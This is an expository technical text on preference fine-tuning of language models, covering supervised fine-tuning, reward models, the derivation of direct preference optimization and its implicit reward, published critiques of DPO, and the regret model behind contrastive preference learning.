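# Implicit rewards in preference fine-tuning, with and without a supervised stage

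## Preferences, rewards and the stages of fine-tuning

Preference fine-tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another AI model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, and training then makes answers of that kind more likely. The older method uses a reward model, a separate network that gives any answer a numerical score. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Since 2023, researchers have developed many direct preference methods, which train the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. These methods still produce a reward, called the implicit reward, which is a score calculated from the probability that the trained model gives a response. Robot controllers can likewise learn from comparisons between two stretches of behaviour.

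Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses, and then train it on preferences. Most direct preference methods have kept that order. It is hard to say how much SFT contributes, partly because the SFT model serves several purposes in the pipeline at once.

### The probability of a response

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, give a formula that, written out factor by factor, reads

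$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1}).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The symbol $\pi$ comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action.

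A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09, the product of the three. This product shrinks quickly as responses get longer. A 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half has probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Logarithms solve this by turning the product into a sum. The three-token response has log-probability $-0.69 - 1.61 - 0.11 = -2.41$, and the 200-token response has log-probability of about $-139$. Logarithms also turn a ratio of two models' probabilities into a difference, and most of the losses in this field consist of such differences.

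Each extra token adds zero or a negative number to a response's log-probability, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. Some methods therefore divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, point out that the result is no longer strictly a probability.

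### Stage one: supervised fine-tuning

A model fresh from pretraining, a base model, continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might carry on with more questions about capitals, whereas a model after SFT answers that it is Paris. SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining but applies it to prompts with good responses attached. For one such pair the loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

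$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

In supervised fine-tuning, trainers normally leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. In robotics, supervised training on demonstrations is called behaviour cloning.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods by the weight each one puts on raising or lowering a token's log-probability. For SFT that weight is 1 for every token of every example, so the loss cannot mark a response as bad, or one good response as better than another, as preference data do.

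### Stage two: a reward model from comparisons

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the second stage in its usual form. The SFT model writes two responses to each prompt, and annotators choose between them. The chosen response is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one $y_l$ (for "lose"). To get from choices to scores one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the common one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It gives every competitor a positive strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. With each strength expressed as $e^r$, where $r$ is a reward, this becomes

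$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

For a reward gap of 1, the model predicts that annotators will pick the higher-scoring response with probability $1/(1 + 0.368)$, or about 0.73. The probability is 0.5 for equal scores, 0.88 for a gap of 2 and 0.95 for a gap of 3.

Only the gap matters. Scores of 0 and 1 make the same prediction as scores of 100 and 101, and adding any amount that depends on the prompt alone changes nothing. A single reward therefore has no meaning by itself, and one cannot compare rewards across prompts without a further convention. The training loss for the reward model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's actual choice:

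$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $\phi$ for the reward model's own parameters. If the model puts the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31; if it puts the rejected one ahead by 1, the loss is 1.31.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is convenient but not obviously true. It assumes that a single score per response explains all comparisons. It also works poorly when annotators are unanimous, because no finite gap between two scores gives a probability of exactly 1, so the loss keeps pushing them apart. Wang and colleagues describe identity preference optimization, an alternative to direct preference optimization, as a response to this problem.

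### Stage three: reinforcement learning with a penalty

In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the high scorers. Left at that, training would push the model towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model:

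$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's own responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

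The divergence between the policy and the reference is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If there are only two possible responses, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, about 0.37. If the favoured response scores one point more than the other, this change raises the average reward by 0.4. The penalty is $\beta$ times the divergence, so it is only 0.04 with $\beta = 0.1$, but 0.37 with $\beta = 1$, which cancels nearly the whole gain. A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so trainers sample responses from the policy and average $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$.

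Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The objective has an exact solution, which is the basis of direct preference optimization, but the classic pipeline instead uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that repeatedly samples responses and limits the size of each update. In its standard form, PPO keeps four models in memory: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a model that estimates future reward.

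Swapping the two distributions in the divergence changes its value, from 0.37 to 0.51 in the example above. Lambert shows that SFT also minimises a KL divergence, with the example data first and the model second. SFT thus penalises the model for giving low probability to anything in the examples. The penalty in stage three averages over the policy's output, so it grows when the policy produces something to which the reference gives low probability.

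By this point the SFT model has been used in four ways. It generated the responses that people compared, provided the initial weights for the reward model, provided the initial weights for the policy, and served as the reference model. Dropping SFT could in principle affect any of these, and an experiment that drops it from all four at once cannot show which of them mattered.

The fine-tuning recipe has grown since OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT in 2022. According to Lambert, InstructGPT used about 10,000 SFT examples, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an open recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024, used about a million SFT examples and a million preference pairs, followed by a short run of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some 2026 recipes start with a shared SFT stage, train several specialist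 models from it and then distil them into one model. Preference training is now one of several stages, but SFT still comes before it in the standard recipes.

### Value, advantage and regret

The formulas so far give one score to each finished response. But robots and language models act in many steps, which reinforcement learning models as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

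Imagine a delivery robot at a junction. The turn itself earns nothing. If the robot takes the short corridor it will collect a reward of 10 at the door, and if it takes the long one, 6. Its current policy picks the short corridor three times in four. Four quantities describe its situation:

- The value of a state is the total future reward that the policy can expect from there. At the junction it is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 6 = 9$.
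- The Q-value belongs to a state and an action together: the expected total if the robot takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Here it is 10 for the short corridor and 6 for the long one.
- The advantage is the Q-value minus the value, or how much better the action is than the policy's average prospects. The short corridor has an advantage of $+1$ and the long one $-3$.
- Regret measures the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. An optimal robot always turns into the short corridor, so the value of the junction is 10 for it, and a turn into the long corridor has an advantage of $-4$ and a regret of 4.

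For an optimal policy, regret is the negative of the advantage. Both turns earn an immediate reward of zero, but their regrets are 0 and 4. Someone who knows the building and sees only the turn would still prefer the first. This is the intuition behind the regret model of preference in contrastive preference learning.

### One action or many

A language model fits this scheme in two ways. In the first, the prompt is the state, and the whole response is a single action that ends the episode. Reinforcement learning researchers call such one-step problems bandits. In the second, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) set out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. This transition is deterministic, unlike in much of robotics, where a gripper may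 slip. Language model trainers usually don't discount later rewards, since every response ends.

The bandit and token views describe the same text but pose different problems. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1000}$ possible responses of 200 tokens, and the bandit view treats each as a separate, indivisible choice. The token view has 100,000 choices at each step, but it introduces the problem of credit assignment, or determining which of the 200 tokens led to a good score.

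In the classic pipeline, the reward model scores complete responses, while PPO updates the policy token by token. Shen and colleagues describe the usual way to connect the two, in which the last token receives the full score and every earlier token receives only its own share of the KL penalty. A separate value model then estimates how much each earlier token contributed. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) regard this combination of response-level scoring and token-level updates as a contradiction. They note that the original derivation of direct preference optimization avoided it by treating the response as one action throughout.

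### What "without SFT" can mean

Papers that do away with supervised fine-tuning do not all do away with the same thing.

A developer can start preference training from the base model (one-stage training) or from a model that has already been through SFT (two-stage training). The two terms describe only the starting weights.

A developer can also merge the SFT loss into the preference loss. Gorbatovski and colleagues write the merged form as

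$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(x, y_w) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(x, y_w, y_l),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the comparison term. The separate stage is gone but imitation is not, because the chosen responses now double as the examples to imitate.

The third possibility is to omit the reference policy, so that the loss uses only the trained model's own probabilities. The model may still have gone through a full SFT stage beforehand. Omitting the reference can be mistaken for removing SFT because the reference is often the SFT model.

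A method can do one of these without doing the others. The table sorts six methods, most from the survey by Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Preference training starts from | SFT merged into the preference loss | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (direct preference optimization), usual form | SFT model | no | yes |
| PAFT, which trains SFT and DPO in parallel and merges the weights | base model | no | yes |
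| UFT, which treats SFT examples as responses with the maximum reward | base model | yes | yes |
| SLiC-HF, a ranking loss with an added SFT term | SFT model | yes | no |
| SimPO (simple preference optimization), after an SFT stage | SFT model | no | no |
| ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), original form | base model | yes | no |

Even these entries are choices rather than fixed properties. Gorbatovski and colleagues also run ORPO after a separate SFT stage, with and without ORPO's own SFT term. When Rafailov and colleagues have preference data but no SFT model to use as the reference, they train one on the chosen responses, which is also SFT.

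The choice of reference model affects what an implicit reward measures. In DPO, the reward is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. If the reference is an SFT model, the reward reflects what changed after SFT. If the reference is the base model, the reward also reflects what the model learned about answering questions in the first place. With no reference, the reward is the model's log-probability, often divided by length, and also reflects what pretraining made likely.

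Several questions follow. Which reward does a policy contain after direct training, and how much does the reference determine it? Can a robot policy learn in the same way if people judge by regret? Does the reward of a whole response divide sensibly among its tokens? During training, the margin between chosen and rejected responses can widen while both become less likely. When do the chosen responses gain probability, and does earlier SFT make a difference? What happened when developers skipped SFT, and can a merged loss replace it? How much SFT data does a model need once researchers have tuned every method with equal care? Does an implicit reward rank new responses as reliably as an explicit reward model trained on the same comparisons?

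## Direct preference optimization: reading a reward from the policy

The penalised objective of the classic pipeline has an exact solution, a formula that gives the best policy for any reward. Researchers knew the formula before 2023 but could make little use of it, because it contains a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward for which a given policy is best. The sum cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt, and their loss, direct preference optimization (DPO), follows in a few lines of algebra.

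### From a reward to its best policy

Take one prompt $x$ and suppose for now that the policy may be any probability distribution over responses. The third stage of the pipeline maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\Big[ r(x,y) - \beta \big( \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big) \Big].$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum. The terms in the bracket then combine into one logarithm, since $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, and the quantity to minimise is

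$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1. They add up to

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

the normaliser, or partition function. Dividing every denominator by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

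and leaves $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$ to minimise. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the divergence reaches its lowest value, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy. It is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to 1.

Here is a case with three possible responses and $\beta = 1$:

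| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^r$ | Optimal probability | $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.263 | −0.642 |
| B | 0.3 | ln 2 = 0.693 | 0.6 | 0.316 | 0.051 |
| C | 0.2 | ln 4 = 1.386 | 0.8 | 0.421 | 0.744 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 1.9, which is $Z$. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.803 and a penalty of 0.161, so it scores 0.642. Leaving the reference unchanged would score 0.485. Always writing C would score −0.223, because the penalty for moving that far from the reference is 1.609.

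### From the policy back to the reward

With three responses anyone can compute $Z$. With $10^{1000}$ of them nobody can, so the formula does not hand a trainer the optimal language model. Taking logarithms and rearranging, however, gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term needs only two log-probabilities, one from each model. The second is still out of reach, but it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus:

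$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right).$$

The last column of the table shows the first term, which is the implicit reward. All three values are 0.642 below the true rewards because they leave out the normaliser term, $\log 1.9$. The gaps between A and B and between B and C are both 0.693, the same as for the true rewards. The margin of C over A is therefore 1.386, and the predicted chance that an annotator picks C over A is $\sigma(1.386) = 0.8$, which also matches the true rewards.

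To train a model, Rafailov and colleagues put the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and fit it to the annotators' choices, exactly as one would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big( \hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) \big), \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \big[ \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big].$$

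Each pair requires four log-probabilities. The two from the frozen reference never change, so a trainer can compute them once in advance. Training doesn't sample from the policy, and it uses only two of the four models that PPO keeps in memory, the policy and the reference. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

### Which reward the policy contains

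Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. An error of this kind in the reward's level leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as with any reward model. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies $Z(x)$ and each of its terms by the same factor.

The DPO paper then proves that every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, provided that the reference gives every response a positive probability. In the example, the rewards (0, 0.693, 1.386) and (100, 100.693, 101.386) belong to one class, and DPO picks out the member (−0.642, 0.051, 0.744). Its normaliser equals 1, meaning that the policy's probabilities add up to 1. Writing the reward in terms of a policy therefore rules out no pattern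 of preferences, as long as the policy can be any distribution.

The theorem also limits what we can infer from an implicit reward. A's negative reward in the example means only that the optimal policy writes A less often than the reference does. The implicit reward also depends on the reference and $\beta$, so a language model has one only once both are fixed. If we keep the optimal policy from the table but switch to a uniform reference, which gives each response a probability of one third, the implicit rewards become −0.236, −0.054 and 0.234, and the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.693 to 0.182. Doubling $\beta$ in the formula would double every gap.

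### The gradient and the role of beta

For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \Big].$$

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Both depend on the same parameters, however, and in practice the chosen response often loses probability too. The sigmoid in front weights the update by the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit reward. This weight starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 when the margin reaches 2, and rises to 0.88 when the margin is −2, meaning that the implicit reward is higher for the rejected response. The factor $\beta$ scales the whole update.

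The weight matters because log-probabilities have no lower bound. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a loss without it, called unlikelihood, which raises $\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and lowers $\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$. This loss can keep decreasing without limit as rejected responses become less likely, and on summarisation the resulting model repeated the word "when" line after line. In DPO, the weight shrinks the gradient as the margin between the implicit rewards grows.

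In the original objective, $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. In the loss, it converts changes in log-probability into reward, so it determines how far the policy must move to match a given preference. The example's rewards imply an 80% preference for C over A, which corresponds to a reward margin of 1.386. The last column below shows the factor by which the odds of C against A must rise to produce that margin.

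| $\beta$ | A | B | C | Rise in the odds of C against A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.311 | 0.238 | 1.32 times |
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.421 | 4 times |
| 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 | about a million times |

Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. A millionfold change in the odds for a whole response amounts to only about 7% per token when spread over 200 tokens.

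These figures assume that annotators sometimes disagree. If 80 of 100 people choose C, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 1.386. If the dataset has only one label for the pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as it does for a reward model when annotators are unanimous. With such data, $\beta$ determines how soon the gradient shrinks but no longer determines the final policy, which depends on when training stops and what the model has learned from other pairs.

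### Where the reference comes from

The derivation holds for any reference model with positive probabilities, including a base model, so it does not require supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The reasons for using an SFT model as the reference are separate from the derivation.

One of them is visible in the formula for $\pi^*$, which only reweights the reference model's probabilities. If a good answer is a million times less likely than a bad one under the reference, it needs a reward advantage of $\beta \log 10^6$ to become equally likely under $\pi^*$. That is 1.4 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 13.8 with $\beta = 1$. Many good answers start at such a disadvantage in a base model that is more likely to continue a list of questions than to answer one, and SFT makes them more likely before preference training begins.

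Rafailov and colleagues give a different reason. Their recipe samples both responses from the reference and then collects labels, so the pairs are text the reference would plausibly write. In practice, people reuse public datasets whose responses came from someone else's SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues use that model as the reference if it is available. Otherwise, they fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses to reduce the mismatch between the distribution that produced the data and DPO's reference.

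The three DPO experiments differed in whether they had an SFT model and where the preference pairs came from. For film reviews, the pairs were sampled from an SFT model trained for the experiment. For summaries of Reddit posts, they came from a different but similarly trained SFT model. For dialogue there was no SFT model, so the experiment used the substitute, which carries some preference information before DPO starts because it was trained on the preferred responses and not the rejected ones.

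### The first experiments

These runs now matter mainly as history, since the largest model had 6 billion parameters. On film reviews, a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the trade-off between reward and KL divergence could be measured. Across 22 runs with several methods and settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of divergence, beating even a version of PPO that could query the classifier directly. Since DPO and PPO optimise the same objective, the result shows that DPO optimised it more effectively in these runs.

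On the Reddit summaries, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to the human-written reference in about 61% of cases, against 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. In direct comparisons, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. When the same models summarised news articles, the win rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. In dialogue, DPO roughly matched drawing 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. That comparison had no working PPO baseline, because the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than the untuned base model.

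Later comparisons, however, mostly favored pipelines with a reward model and fresh samples over purely offline methods such as DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes academic, industrial and open-source tests with this result. The gap is puzzling if both approaches have the same optimum, so theorists have looked for an explanation in the assumptions of the derivation.

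### What the comparisons leave open

The equivalence is well supported in theory. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives a short proof that DPO and the pipeline have the same optimal policy whenever the reward model's loss has a minimum. Swamy and colleagues prove a version for restricted models, in which the two methods are equivalent if the reward model can express the same rewards as the policy and the policy class contains the optimum that DPO would reach without restrictions. Neither result depends on the number or variety of comparisons.

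The DPO loss shares an optimum with the pipeline, but minimizing it does not guarantee a good policy. If annotators only ever compared A and C from the three responses above, the loss would fix only the ratio of C's probability to A's, at 1.6. The optimal policy (0.263, 0.316, 0.421) satisfies this, but so does (0.05, 0.87, 0.08), which gives B nearly all the probability and gives C, the best response, less than half of what the reference did. *C2-DPO* (2025) makes the general point that the loss supplies one equation for two unknown probabilities, so both can shrink towards zero while the margin stays correct.

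A reward model trained on the same comparisons has no data on B either. The pipeline still guards against drift towards B, because reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy and applies the divergence penalty to them. The second policy has a divergence of 0.738 from the reference, compared with 0.161 for the first, so it would need enough extra reward to offset the larger penalty. DPO computes its log-ratios only on responses in the dataset, so it doesn't penalize drift towards B.

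Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, turned this into a theorem about coverage, meaning how well the reference's distribution covers the responses that a policy might produce. DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if there is global coverage. This means that the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ stays below some constant for every policy in the class and every response. The pipeline requires this only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference. If the class includes policies that always write one particular response, the constant must be at least as large as the number of possible responses. A language model with $10^{1000}$ possible responses formally satisfies the condition, since it gives no response a probability of exactly zero, but a guarantee with such a large constant is too weak to be useful. The paper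 also proposes adding a KL penalty, computed on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy, to the DPO loss. On Reddit summaries, this method achieved a higher win rate than plain DPO and stayed closer to the reference.

The effect of DPO on good responses that appear in no pair is less settled. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that DPO cannot promote them, however low the loss falls, because no part of the gradient targets them. Song and colleagues find that it can if the model's shared parameters transfer what it learns from the observed responses to better unseen ones, and that without such sharing DPO may promote bad responses instead. The two positions are compatible because the loss has no term for absent responses, so their probabilities depend on how the model generalises. A developer can reduce the risk by building the pairs from responses that the model is likely to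 write. The original recipe relies on the SFT model for this.

### What the policy cannot express

The derivation assumed the policy could be any distribution, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then fits the nearest reward that the policy can express. This is the true reward if the policy can express it. Otherwise, which reward counts as nearest depends on how often each pair of responses appears in the data.

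They construct a case with three responses, true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a uniform reference, so poor coverage by the reference cannot explain the result. The policy has one adjustable number $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Raising $\theta$ therefore makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. Nearly all comparisons are between the first response and the third. The first usually wins, so DPO raises $\theta$. With $\beta = 1$, $\theta$ settles near 1, which gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 under the reference to 1.85, although every label was sound. Optimising the penalised objective directly with the true reward would give $\theta$ of about −1, a probability of 0.67 for the best response and an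 average reward of 2.42.

So the pipeline does better when the policy is too simple, provided that the reward model is good. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses the other cases, assuming unlimited data. When both models are expressive enough, the two methods perform equally well. When the policy could represent the optimum but the reward model cannot represent the true reward, DPO does at least as well, because the pipeline loses information in the reward model. This case is realistic, since InstructGPT combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. When both models are too weak, the result depends on the details, unless the two model classes are equally expressive, in which case the methods again perform equally well.

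DPO and a separately trained reward model also differ when data are finite. Shi and colleagues consider a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model built to look for few features has an error of order $k \log d / n$ after $n$ comparisons, whereas DPO's is at least of order $d/n$, because rewriting the reward as a policy destroys the sparse structure. For 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the two bounds are roughly $92/n$ and $10{,}000/n$, ignoring constants. Swamy and colleagues reach a similar view from their experiments. They argue that when judging an answer is easier than producing one, a simple reward model is easier to learn than the policy, and reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. These results concern how a reward generalises from limited comparisons and are consistent with the algebra behind DPO.

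### Must the reference already favour the chosen response?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, do dispute the link between the two objectives. They argue that the derivation hides an assumption, namely that the optimal policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. From the formula for $\pi^*$, this holds only if

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

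The reference model may favour the rejected response by a log-probability margin of at most the reward gap divided by $\beta$. If the margin is larger, they claim, DPO and the pipeline optimise fundamentally different objectives.

Suppose the reference assigns probability 0.1 to the chosen response and 0.9 to the rejected one. Annotators prefer the chosen response three times in four, which corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 3$, or 1.10. With $\beta = 1$ the condition fails, since $\log(0.1/0.9)$ is −2.20. The pipeline's optimum is proportional to $0.1 \times 3$ and $0.9 \times 1$, which gives probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so the policy is still more likely to write the rejected response.

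DPO reaches the same optimum. When the policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.25 and the rejected response 0.75, the implicit rewards are $\log 2.5 = 0.92$ and $\log 0.83 = -0.18$. The margin is 1.10, the predicted preference is 75%, and the average loss over the annotators' mixed labels is 0.56, the lowest possible value. A policy with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would favour the chosen response, but its margin of 2.60 would raise the loss to 0.72. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their appendices that the substitution is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours, and that the pipeline's optimum favours the rejected response in these cases.

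Their proof that the objectives diverge assumes that the chosen response wins every time. A larger margin then always lowers the DPO loss, so the pipeline's optimum cannot minimize it. But this step doesn't use the condition that is supposed to have failed. It would also apply to a reference policy that gives each response probability 0.5, where the condition holds and the theorem implies that the objectives are equivalent. The proof also compares DPO trained on one-sided labels with a pipeline that uses the true reward. If the pipeline's reward model were trained on the same labels, its reward gap would grow towards infinity, and so would the pipeline's margin.

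A positive margin means that training has moved the policy towards the chosen response relative to the reference, not that the policy is now more likely to write the chosen response than the rejected one. Lowering $\beta$ can achieve the latter. In the example, the two responses become equally likely at $\beta = 0.5$, and below that the chosen one is more likely. Yang and colleagues are right that DPO's gradient may be weak by the time a pair approaches that point. If the reference favours the rejected response by 47 units of log-probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.009 when the two become equally likely.

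This is probably not desirable for every pair, since a good answer can be less probable than a poor one merely because it is longer. Yang and colleagues report that 45.5% of the pairs in a common dataset violate their condition when Llama-3-8B-Instruct is the reference and $\beta$ is 0.1. In those data the reference's log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.7, while the reward gap divided by $\beta$ averages 0.20. The average reward gap is therefore 0.02, and under the Bradley-Terry model annotators would choose the better response only about 50.5% of the time at that gap. The 45.5% is thus essentially the share of pairs in which the chosen response was less probable than the rejected one under the reference, and it is weak evidence about whether DPO's objective matches the pipeline's.

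Their experiments bear more directly on the value of a good supervised stage. They deliberately spoiled the reference by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO from it on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, DPO's length-corrected win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. Their own variant, constrained preference optimization, which requires a larger margin where the reference gives the responses low probability, scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%. The larger margin evidently helped, but probably not for the stated reason. When they kept plain DPO but treated every reference log-ratio below zero as zero, which removes the supposed fault directly, the unspoiled model reached only 23.9%, against 34.0% with their variant. The spoiled model was both the reference and the starting point for training, so we can't tell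 from these runs which role did the damage.

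## Contrastive preference learning: policies from regret in sequential tasks

DPO compares two finished responses to the same prompt. Preference training for robots usually compares short clips of behaviour, which can start in different places and end long before the robot finishes its task. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) is a direct preference method for such clips. Its loss resembles DPO's, but its derivation starts from a different assumption about how people choose, and its basic form has no reference policy.

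### Judging a clip by its regret

Most methods for learning from clips, or segments, assume that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple case where this assumption fails. Suppose a robot earns 1 point on reaching its goal and nothing before that. Two segments in which it doesn't reach the goal have a partial return of zero, even if it moves towards the goal in one and away from it in the other. Under the partial-return model, people would be equally likely to choose either segment, though most would surely pick the one where the robot gets closer.

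Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a segment $\tau$ by its regret, the total shortfall of its actions from optimal ones:

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{t} \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \big] = -\sum_{t} A^*(s_t, a_t).$$

The starred quantities are the value, Q-value and advantage under an optimal policy. The probability that a person prefers one segment to another is the sigmoid of the difference in regret.

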